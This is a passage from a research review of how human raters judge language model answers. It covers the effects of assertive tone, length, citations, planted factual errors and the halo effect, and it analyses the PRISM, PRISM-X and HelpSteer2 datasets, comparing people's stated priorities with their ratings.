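The researchers' own figures are also uncertain. If they split their 300 checks evenly, they read about 60 answers for each instruction, so the rates of 24.6% and 12.5% represent roughly 14 and 6 answers. They also expected certain results, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The raters' marks are stronger evidence because they cover all 1,500 answers.

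Complex language had no comparable effect. Raters marked factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. Complexity and assertiveness were hard to separate, since answers in simple words also seemed less assertive. But vocabulary probably doesn't explain the effect of tone, because the instructions about vocabulary barely changed how often raters marked factual errors.

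Assertiveness correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. These figures are less informative than the error marks, because the third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is likely to be more persuasive than a bad one whatever its tone. The instructions themselves had a smaller effect. Answers written to sound sure scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones, while those written to sound unsure scored worst.

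Some of those low scores were fair. One model, told to sound unsure, was asked how to make sloe gin. It replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater could mark this answer down as unhelpful without minding its tone. High scores didn't require an assertive tone either. Answers from Command 52B, a Cohere model, sounded less assertive than Llama 2's at the same level of quality. The study is therefore better evidence that an assertive tone hides mistakes than that raters reward the tone for its own sake.

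Rewriting an answer can also change its tone unintentionally. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text. Participants saw a scientific finding written by a person next to a model's version of the same claim and, without knowing which was which, chose the one that sounded more confident. Researchers who use a model to change an answer's length or vocabulary could use the same comparison to check that its tone stayed the same.

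### How an overall impression affects separate ratings

The mismatched answers that Hosking and colleagues used as an attention check in their first study also work as a perturbation in which only the answer's fit to the prompt changes. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so the mismatched one should on average have contained as many false statements and contradictions as the other.

Raters correctly gave the mismatched answer a lower quality score more than 97% of the time. Their marks for repetition and refusal stayed about the same, but they marked it more often for contradicting itself and for factual errors.

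Hosking and colleagues' explanation is that a bad first impression affects the separate marks, which psychologists call the halo effect. This fits the marks for both factual errors and self-contradiction. Some raters may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "not a correct answer to this question", but that can't easily explain the marks for self-contradiction, because a rater can judge self-contradiction from the answer alone.

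Because of the halo effect, separate ratings for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness aren't independent measurements. If raters dislike an answer because it is off topic, they may mark it down for accuracy as well. Low accuracy ratings will then go with low preference, and a regression will give perceived accuracy a large weight, even though the preference caused the accuracy rating. This can make raters seem to apply their stated criterion more faithfully than they do.

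The effect probably didn't extend to refusal and repetition because raters can see them directly in the answer. The experiment on tone gives some reason to doubt this for repetition. Raters marked repetition in 1.2% of the answers written to sound sure, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For ordinary answers, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. Each of the researchers' figures again rests on only a few answers.

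### Answers with known errors

For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji chose 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write six versions of the answer to each. One version was correct. Three had deliberate factual errors: one minor error, about three minor errors, or about three major ones. The other two were factually correct, but one had spelling mistakes typical of an advanced learner of English and the other had grammatical mistakes typical of an intermediate learner. GPT-4 wrote each version in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that didn't follow the instructions.

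They then compared every pair of versions in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. The crowd was 377 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were experts in English but not necessarily in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. It is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

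$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_a - R_b)/400}}$$

$R_a$ and $R_b$ are the two versions' ratings. The correct 100-word answer had the highest rating from both groups, 1091 from the crowd and 1162 from the experts. The table shows its expected share of wins against other versions, calculated with the formula and counting a tie as half a win.

| The correct 100-word answer against: | Crowd | Experts |
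|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, but half the length | 67% | 68% |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its crowd rating more than adding about three major errors did. Using the crowd's ratings, the formula gives the long answer with major errors a 58% chance of beating the short, correct one in a direct comparison. Using the experts' ratings, it gives the short, correct answer a 69% chance of winning.

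Wu and Aji's best-known conclusion is that judges penalise factual errors less than brevity or bad grammar. The crowd's ratings support the part about brevity, but human ratings give little support to the part about grammar. The crowd rated answers with grammatical mistakes only 10 points below those with major factual errors. That gap means very little, because the same crowd rated short answers with one minor error 32 points above short answers with none. The experts rated ungrammatical answers more than 200 points above those with major factual errors. Only the study's two LLM judges, GPT-4 and Claude, clearly rated ungrammatical answers lower.

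The crowd's 59% for major errors is close to the 63% that Li and colleagues estimated for severe errors in Chatbot Arena. Li and colleagues relied on GPT-4 to find errors in ordinary answers, while Wu and Aji knew where the errors were because they had planted them, which made the answers artificial. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, the similar results make it less likely that either figure is only a product of its method.

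Some of the major errors were absurd. One answer recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. Raters who saw this answer and didn't prefer the correct one were probably not reading closely, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Agreement between the crowd and the experts was barely above chance (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Careless reading weakens the effect of errors much more than the effect of length, because people can see which answer is longer without reading either.

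Judges may also have preferred longer answers partly because Wu and Aji asked them to consider "the level of detail", among other qualities. The planted errors sometimes changed more than an answer's accuracy. The correct answer about stress recommends regular exercise and enough sleep, while the version with minor errors recommends running a marathon, sleeping for ten hours and meditating with a professional "like John Zen". The second version is also more specific, and some raters may have liked that.

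The experts' figures are rough too. With 200 comparisons among 12 versions, each version appeared only about 33 times, so chance could easily produce a difference of 50 points. Chance is much less likely to explain the 270-point gap between their ratings of the correct answer and the one with major errors.

### Length and hedging when the researchers know the right answer

Most later experiments have asked people how much they believe or trust a single answer, instead of which of two they prefer. These ratings measure a perceived attribute rather than a preference, but they can show whether a cue misleads people about accuracy.

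*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest test of length and hedging. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were hard enough that most people couldn't rely on their own knowledge. In the main experiment, 179 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The answer to a given question was the same in every style, so the wording couldn't affect its accuracy.

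People gave an answer a higher probability of being correct when the model sounded surer. They also gave higher probabilities for long explanations than for short ones, and for short ones than for none. The longer text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence separated the two with an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both are little better than guessing, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between them. The effect of length is hard to explain as a preference for useful detail, since participants were judging only whether the answer was correct.

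Steyvers and colleagues also found that tone can help. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. When the researchers kept only the trials where the wording matched this internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Relying on tone is a reasonable strategy if models sound unsure when they are likely to be wrong.

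Models hedge more when they are wrong, but only to a small extent. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so raters are right to trust hedged answers less. But because most wrong answers sound as sure as right ones, tone alone distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. In the lens model's terms, hedging has a small but nonzero true weight as a cue to accuracy.

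Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, used a newer model, GPT-5, and got a different result for length. They showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers of 42 to 150 words. In seven of the answers, they had changed the final conclusion to the wrong one and left the preceding reasoning intact. A reader could catch the error without outside knowledge, because the conclusion no longer followed from the reasoning.

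The estimated chance of catching a wrong conclusion was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. This doesn't fit a simple rule that longer answers are more convincing, but it isn't strong evidence against one because the ranges of uncertainty overlap (36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones). Friedman and colleagues also didn't vary the length of the answer to a given problem. They sorted the answers into three groups by length afterwards, which left only two or three wrong answers in a typical group, so one easy problem could have raised the figure for medium answers. The low detection rates are more informative than the differences between them. Participants earned $70 an hour and only had to judge whether the answers were correct, yet they accepted most of the wrong conclusions in the short and long answers.

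### Citations, warnings and polish

Citations are easier to test than tone because a researcher can add them without changing the answer's wording. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Replies came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links picked at random from those for earlier participants' questions. The researchers added the links after the model had written its text, so the links couldn't have made the replies more accurate, though nobody checked whether the replies were correct.

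Citations raised trust, though random ones raised it less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one did. People hovered over the links to see their addresses in only about 10% of the answers that had links. When they checked random links this way, their trust was no higher than for answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be chance). Checking seems to remove the trust a random citation adds. But Ding and colleagues didn't assign people to check, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look.

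Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people representative of American adults. It used real text from Google's AI search summaries on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. On average, references raised trust, and it made no difference whether they were valid, invented or broken. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and policies against inflation.

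The two experiments had conflicting results on whether people discount bad references. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues' random links belonged to other people's questions, so readers could tell from the address alone that a link was irrelevant, whereas an invented reference can look relevant.

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how certain the model was about each part of its answer, without changing the text. The highlighting lowered trust, even in a version that marked the most certain passages in green as well as the least certain in orange. An explanation of how AI search works made no difference on average.

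A more polished style doesn't always make people trust a text more. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with versions a language model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions for clarity and excitement, but they were divided on trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the human text and others the model's. The raters were judging scientific prose, not answers to their own questions. Some of them also took features such as bullet lists and uniform sentence length as signs that a model had been involved.

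## Surveys of priorities compared with the same people's ratings

In most experiments on tone, length and planted errors, the researchers didn't ask the raters what they valued, so the ratings can't be compared with stated priorities. The most direct test is to have people state their priorities and then rate answers. If the priorities guide the ratings, someone who says that factual answers matter most should favor them more strongly than someone who mainly wants creativity does.

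### How PRISM records priorities and ratings

PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), contains both people's stated priorities and their ratings of AI answers. In late 2023, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They moved a slider to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The software recorded each position as a number from 0 to 100 but didn't display it. Participants also wrote a few sentences in their own words telling an imaginary AI how to behave. The most common adjective in these texts was "factual", followed by "accurate".

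Participants then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues didn't tell participants what counted as a good answer.

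After each conversation, participants scored the first-turn answer they had rated highest on seven of the qualities in the survey. They then scored how much each quality had mattered to their choice, using statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". PRISM therefore records each of these qualities as a general priority, a perceived attribute of one answer and a reason for choosing it. Perceived attributes and reasons correlated strongly with each other, except for safety. Both correlated only weakly with the general priorities.

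Kirk and colleagues also tried to keep length from influencing the ratings by telling the models to write no more than 50 words. The models often wrote more, and answers to the same prompt still differed in length.

### Which features the ratings rewarded

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 first-turn answers from 7,978 of these conversations. Their regression predicts the rating itself instead of which answer wins:

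$$y_{cj} = \beta_1 x_{j,1} + \cdots + \beta_{12} x_{j,12} + m_j + p_j + \alpha_c + e_{cj}$$

Here $y_{cj}$ is the rating of answer $j$ in conversation $c$, $x_{j,k}$ is the answer's value on feature $k$, one of twelve, and $\beta_k$ is the weight of that feature. The terms $m_j$ and $p_j$ adjust for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen, and $e_{cj}$ is the unexplained remainder.

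The term $\alpha_c$ is a conversation fixed effect, a separate constant for each conversation. It absorbs everything the answers in a conversation share, such as a difficult prompt or a generous rater. If one person's ratings run from 70 to 95 and another's from 10 to 60, only the differences within each set affect the weights.

A program computed the twelve features from the text, and seven of them were proxies for the qualities in the survey. The table shows how important participants said each quality was and the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in its proxy, measured among answers to the same prompt.

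| Quality | Mean stated importance | Text proxy | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | Density of numbers and capitalised words | −0.51 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | Few cut-off endings, repetitions or invented turns of dialogue | +1.58 |
| Safety | 80.5 | Warnings and caveats | +0.05 |
| Range of viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | +0.65 |
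| Creativity | 69.8 | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 54.2 | Similarity to the user's self-description | +0.83 |

The survey hadn't covered the other five features. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the largest weight of any feature. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.93 points higher, and in refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" with a rating 2.14 points lower.

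These weights are small compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a conversation. The model's identity and the answer's position explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations. Adding the seven proxies raised this to 22.6%, adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%. An earlier, simpler regression by Kirk and colleagues also found that ratings rose with length and fell with refusals, but it explained only 6% of the variation.

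Length might partly be a proxy for better content, since neither this analysis nor the regressions on Chatbot Arena votes measured whether an answer was correct. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in those on any subject, and it rose with the length of the prompt. A longer answer to a contentious question can cover more than one side, so some of this preference may be sensible.

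In PRISM's later turns, participants rated two answers from the same model to the same prompt, so differences between models couldn't affect the result. Length still had a weight of +1.84 points, and refusals had a weight of −0.81 points.

### Three measures of the same quality

The weights above are averages over everyone. To find out whether stated priorities predict what a particular person rewards, Chen and colleagues let each weight vary with the person's priorities, which statisticians call moderation:

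$$\text{weight of feature } k \text{ for person } i = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

$S_{ik}$ is the importance person $i$ gave to the quality that feature $k$ stands for. If $\gamma_k$ is positive, people who gave the quality more importance also rewarded the feature more.

Most people put their sliders for factuality, helpfulness and fluency near the top, which makes it hard to tell their priorities apart. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted each person's average across the seven sliders from each of their scores, then divided by the spread of that person's scores. Someone who gives factuality 100 and everything else 70 has a strong relative priority for factuality. The researchers left out the 33 people who gave all seven sliders the same score, which shows no relative priority.

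Averaged over the seven text proxies, $\gamma$ was 0.09, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.30). Helpfulness came closest to the expected pattern. The average weight on its proxy, similarity to the prompt, was 3.69 points, and it rose by 0.69 for each standard deviation of extra priority for helpfulness. This increase was not significant after a correction for testing seven qualities, although it was in a version using the original slider scores. For factuality, the estimate was −0.30, with a standard error of 0.28, so people who prioritized factuality gave its proxy no detectable extra weight.

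That proxy counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, ignoring words capitalised only because they start a sentence, so it doesn't measure correctness. Giving two distances in kilometres would raise the score of the wrong answer about summer by the same amount whether the distances were true or false. The result shows that people who say they value factual answers don't give extra weight to numbers and names, but it doesn't show that they fail to reward the truth.

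The proxy, the density of numbers and names, also had almost no association with how factual participants perceived their chosen answers to be (0.01 on a standardised scale). Length had the strongest association of the twelve features, at 0.09. Participants were not necessarily mistaken about longer answers, because the survey asked about "factual and informative" responses as one item. A longer answer may well be more informative, and participants had no way to say that it was informative but wrong.

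Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with two measures closer to participants' perceptions. One was a composite of all twelve features, each weighted by how well it predicted the perceived quality. In the composite for factuality, length counts for more than numbers and names.

The other measure profiled the model that wrote the answer and ignored the answer's text. A model's profile for factuality was the average score that other participants gave its chosen answers for being factual and informative. People who care about factuality might see more of it everywhere, so the researchers first removed the part of each score that the scorer's priorities predicted. They built the composites and profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

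The table gives the average $\gamma$ over the seven qualities for each measure.

| Measure of each quality | Tested separately | All three tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Composite of twelve features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

With the profiles, stated priorities did predict ratings. Participants who placed a higher priority on a quality gave relatively higher ratings to answers from models that other people saw as strong on it. For factuality alone, the estimate was 0.71 (standard error 0.34) when the researchers tested the three measures together. The composites fall between the proxies and the profiles, but after correction the data can't reliably separate them from either.

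Models with a good reputation for one quality tended to have a good reputation for all seven. The average correlation between the profiles was 0.92, so a high priority for factuality might actually reflect a stronger taste for good models in general. When Chen and colleagues removed each model's average over the seven qualities, $\gamma$ fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different quality, such as factuality with creativity, $\gamma$ averaged −0.06. Priorities for particular qualities therefore carry some information, though much of the 0.93 seems to come from what the profiles have in common.

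Perceived factuality is not correctness either. A model that made confident mistakes could have an excellent profile if most participants believed it.

The link is also too weak to help predict individual choices. A regression with no information about the participant put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding people's priorities and the models' profiles changed that accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing the regression with a more flexible model, still without any personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

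### Requests for shorter or longer answers

After each conversation, participants could write what was good or bad about it and what they would change. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests for shorter answers, such as complaints that an answer was too wordy, and requests for longer or more detailed ones. By these rules, 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers, and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones.

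The researchers gave each conversation a score based on the participant's other conversations. The score was the share in which the participant asked for shorter answers minus the share in which they asked for longer ones. The weight on length was 6.16 rating points lower at a score of 1 than at a score of 0. Few people ask for shorter answers every time, but someone who did so in one conversation out of five would have a weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who never mentioned length. Since the average weight was 5.56, this person would still tend to rate longer answers higher, but by a smaller margin.

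The link held when the researchers used only requests from conversations that came before the ratings they were predicting. Relative priorities on the seven sliders did not detectably improve the prediction of the length weight, but the original slider scores did. People who said it was more important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less, which the researchers hadn't expected and didn't explain.

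Requests that people wrote after a conversation showed no link with the ratings from that conversation, possibly because the requests describe the particular answers on offer. Someone who has just seen four very short answers may ask for more detail even if they don't normally prefer long answers.

The rules also found only about a fifth of the requests in a sample of comments read by an independent coder, and about three quarters of what they flagged as requests were genuine. They caught explicit requests but missed many indirect ones, such as requests for more options. This makes the 7% and 24% too low and the size of the link less certain.

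Even so, these comments show that some people know something about how they respond to length, which they could not express with the seven sliders. When Chen and colleagues added the comments to their prediction of individual choices, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points. That was the only statistically significant gain from personal information, and it might not remain significant after correcting for the number of sources they tried.

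### Reasons and perceived qualities

Participants rated their reasons for a particular choice after the prompt "I chose this response because...", so these ratings might be closer to what drove the choice than a survey completed beforehand. Chen and colleagues tested whether the ratings matched measured features of the text. When the chosen answer scored higher than its rivals on the text proxy for a quality, participants rated that quality as only slightly more important to their choice (0.031 on a standardised scale). The figure for length, which wasn't one of the reasons offered, was 0.045.

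Participants' perception of how well the answer had done on the quality was a far better predictor, at 0.55. When the regression included this perception, the figures for the proxy and for length fell to 0.013 and 0.026. Participants who gave factuality as a reason were those who saw the answer as factual, and the answer's measurable features did little to predict who they would be.

Each reason was also associated mainly with the perception of the same quality. The association was between 0.20 and 0.58 for the matching perception, and averaged between 0.00 and 0.07 for the other six. This suggests that the reasons didn't come only from a general good impression. If they had, perceived creativity should have predicted factuality as a reason almost as well as perceived factuality did.

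This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. Participants gave both sets of ratings one after the other, about an answer they had already chosen, on sliders with nearly identical wording. Someone who had just scored an answer highly for being factual would find it natural to say they chose it for that reason. The results are consistent with participants reporting their true reasons, but also with participants inferring plausible reasons from the scores they had just given.

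### Why priorities and weights might not match

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak link between priorities and text proxies, and more than one may be true.

Two results suggest that people have some insight into what they reward. A better measure of each quality improved the match between stated priorities and ratings, which it shouldn't have done if people had no insight, and people's comments about length predicted how they treated length. These results don't show that people have a great deal of insight, because six conversations are too few to reveal what one person rewards.

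Participants seemed to differ in stable ways. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer the shorter answer when everything else is equal. But when Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

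Policy capturing would therefore fail for individual participants. In a simulation with realistic differences between people, the correlation between the two halves was 0.044 for length. By standard reliability formulas, even perfectly accurate reports would correlate at only about 0.29 with the weights estimated from all of each person's conversations. The moderation test partly avoids this problem because it pools everyone's ratings, but it can detect only patterns that many people share.

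*Moral Change or Noise?* describes a setting where self-reports are easier to check. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had people choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described only by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption. Apart from a few repeated and test cases, the researchers set the features independently and at random, so they weren't correlated the way length and headings are in AI answers.

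Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. At the end of the fifth session, the 132 people who completed it scored how much each of the eight features had influenced them and ranked the features. They could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with each feature's importance in a logistic regression fitted to that person's choices. They measured importance with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it.

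The scores matched the recovered importance less well for people whose choices were more consistent, which surprised Keswani and colleagues. They attribute this to these people relying on very few features but reporting that more of them had mattered. Less consistent people used many features and reported many, so their scores were closer. The difference between groups was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the rankings and written strategies did not differ significantly. People may therefore be better at putting features in order than at saying how little the minor ones count. If raters of AI answers do the same, a rater could truthfully rank accuracy first and still exaggerate the influence of several other qualities.

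But Keswani and colleagues compared the groups only with each other, not with an outside standard such as another participant's guess, so their results can't show whether the reports were good enough to count as self-knowledge. People's choices were also inconsistent. When shown the same pair of patients again, they changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

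Poor measurement explains much of the result in PRISM better than ignorance does. Most text proxies were only weakly related to the perceptions they were supposed to represent, and measures closer to those perceptions had a stronger link with priorities. A survey can also ask about things that the rated texts barely show. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers how much they valued qualities such as a gripping plot, rich characters and skilful language. Each reader then chose between 100 pairs of literary passages, most of them by human authors. The passages were about 150 words long, which is enough to judge the language but rarely the plot.

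Stated tastes did little to help predict these choices. A model trained on 90 of a reader's own choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, and models trained on many readers' choices didn't reliably do better when survey answers were added. But the comparison favors the personal models. Chung and colleagues tested each one after each of ten rounds of training, on at most ten choices at a time, and reported the round with the best test score. If the rounds were independent, a model that guessed at random would score about 74% by this method. They aren't independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but 75.8% is probably too high. The models that used the survey were tested on hundreds of choices, so picking the best round raised their scores much less.

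Readers who judged the same pairs also disagreed with one another, with agreement of only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single weight for "skilful language" would therefore hide differences in what readers consider skilful.

Priorities may match the model profiles better partly because each profile averages many people's scores, which makes it much less noisy than a measure based on one answer. When Chen and colleagues compared profiles from two halves of the raters, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, depending on the quality. The composites predicted new perceptions at only 0.01 to 0.12. The profiles also cover only answers that somebody had chosen, so they describe each model at its best.

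Finally, a person may not have one fixed weight for each feature. The estimated weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. A slider for how important something is in general can't show that someone wants a short answer about a recipe and a long one about abortion law.

### The same people two years later

People's stated wishes seem to last, so changing wishes probably don't explain why a survey might fail to predict ratings. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants for *PRISM-X*. By then 32% of them used language models daily, up from 5% in 2023. When shown the instructions they had written for an imaginary AI two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Some may have agreed because they knew the words were their own, much as most raters in Wu's experiment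 justified an answer they hadn't chosen. But 47% edited the text, usually only a little, so many had apparently read it with some care.

The returning participants compared four models without knowing which was which. All were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, newer than the models in PRISM but small by current standards. One was the ordinary version. Another was trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third was trained the same way but also learned a separate adjustment for each participant. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt. For some participants the description included only demographic details, and for others it also summarized their written wishes and past ratings.

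| Model | Chosen after the first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a personal adjustment | 31.8% |
| Trained on everybody's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary version | 22.0% |
| Description of the participant in the prompt | 17.7% |

The personal adjustment added little to training on everyone's ratings, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that personal information barely improves predictions. Describing the participant in the prompt made the model less popular, in large part because it led the model to write the shortest answers of the four. Once Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the model's disadvantage in people's choices was no longer significant.

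Length still mattered in 2025. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 61%. The researchers also had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, grade the conversations on four traits from 1 to 10. With length held constant, each additional point for specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for attempting to build a personal relationship. The fourth trait, taking a clear position, made no difference.

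The models trained on PRISM ratings had moved in the same direction. Their first answers were 71 characters longer on average than the other models', and they scored about half a point higher for both specificity and sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were correct. GPT-5.4 graded specificity by how concrete and tailored the content was, so precise mistakes could have scored as high as accurate details.

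## The reasons raters give for particular choices

The sliders in PRISM record what people value in general. A rater can also explain a single choice right after making it. A reader can check that explanation against the answers and the instructions, but also needs the labels from many comparisons to find out what produced the choice.

PRISM's ratings of reasons couldn't settle this, partly because participants had to pick from a fixed list of qualities. Raters who explain their choices in their own words can name any quality.

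### What the raters of HelpSteer2 wrote

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker Nvidia, released what they believe is the first public dataset of general-purpose preference labels with explanations written by people. Annotators supplied by Scale AI read a prompt and two answers. They scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one and wrote a justification averaging about four sentences. Three to five people usually judged each pair.

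The instructions listed four criteria in order of importance: following the prompt, correctness, formatting and clarity. They told raters to search the internet when unsure of a fact, penalise needless length, and pick the shorter of two otherwise tied answers.

Wang and colleagues examined 6,618 justifications, one per comparison, to find out which qualities raters mentioned. They first counted words associated with the five scored qualities, such as "accurate" and "concise", but these words appeared in fewer than a third of the justifications. Because raters can make the same point in many ways, the researchers then had a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, answer a series of yes-or-no questions about each justification, such as whether it discussed how truthful the answers were. The questions covered the five scored qualities and 24 other factors from Sharma and colleagues' work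 on sycophancy.

| What the justification discussed | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness or understanding | 77.5% |
| How informative the answers were | 63.7% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| How well written they were | 38.0% |
| Relevance to the prompt | 36.7% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity or succinctness | 23.6% |
| Truthfulness | 16.0% |
| Structure | 13.5% |

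Wang and colleagues classed 11 of the 24 added factors, including truthfulness, relevance and structure, as closely related to the scored qualities. Raters mentioned at least one of these 11 in 90.1% of justifications. Only 5.9% of justifications discussed any of ten "stylistic" factors, such as friendliness, humour and assertiveness, and 1.4% discussed whether an answer matched the prompt's writing style or agreed with the user's beliefs. The researchers infer that their guidance made raters focus on substance.

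The figures would be the same if a friendly or assertive tone had swayed many raters who didn't mention it. A paid rater who has read that correctness matters more than formatting has little reason to write that one answer sounded nicer, and may not know that tone affected the choice. The instructions also included sample justifications, so raters had seen examples of acceptable reasons.

The 5.9% for "stylistic" reasons also excludes length and formatting, which Wang and colleagues counted among the intended qualities because the instructions told raters to consider them. The figure for correctness includes completeness, so a rater who liked the longer answer because it included more information would count as discussing correctness. Only 16% of justifications discussed truthfulness itself.

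Raters can also discuss a quality that didn't affect their choice. One of the sample justifications in the instructions says that both answers are correct, then gives style, formatting and additional facts as the reasons for preferring one. A model asked whether this text discusses correctness should answer yes, even though correctness made no difference to the choice.

No question covered position, which influenced choices in the stocking experiment though nobody mentioned it. Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters favoured the answer they read last.

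### Checking the reasons against the labels

A regression on the same comparisons could separate the two readings. It would need each pair's differences in length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user, a check of correctness by someone other than the raters, and a record of which features each justification mentioned:

$$\log \frac{P(a \text{ beats } b)}{P(b \text{ beats } a)} = \sum_k (w_k + v_k m_k)\, d_k$$

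Here $d_k$ is the difference between the answers on feature $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the rater's justification mentions that feature and 0 otherwise. The feature's weight is $w_k$ when the rater leaves it out and $w_k + v_k$ when the rater mentions it. Suppose feature $k$ is friendliness. If $w_k$ is close to zero, raters mostly left friendliness out because it hadn't affected them. If $w_k$ is clearly positive, friendliness made raters more likely to choose an answer even when they didn't mention it.

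A positive result would be more convincing than a null one, because $w_k$ is biased downward. Raters are more likely to mention friendliness when they picked the friendlier answer, which removes some of that answer's wins from the comparisons where nobody mentioned friendliness.

Nobody seems to have published this regression for HelpSteer2. The closest substitute is in *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, which reports simple correlations for the scores raters gave individual answers. Helpfulness correlated 0.943 with correctness, but only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.08 with the answer's length in characters. On their face, these correlations support Wang and colleagues, since correctness scores account for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness scores and length for less than 1%.

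But the correctness scores are the raters' own judgments, and the same people scored both qualities. A good overall impression could have raised both scores, as in the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues found. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts. A one-line answer to a simple question and a long answer to a request for an essay can both deserve top scores, which would hide a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

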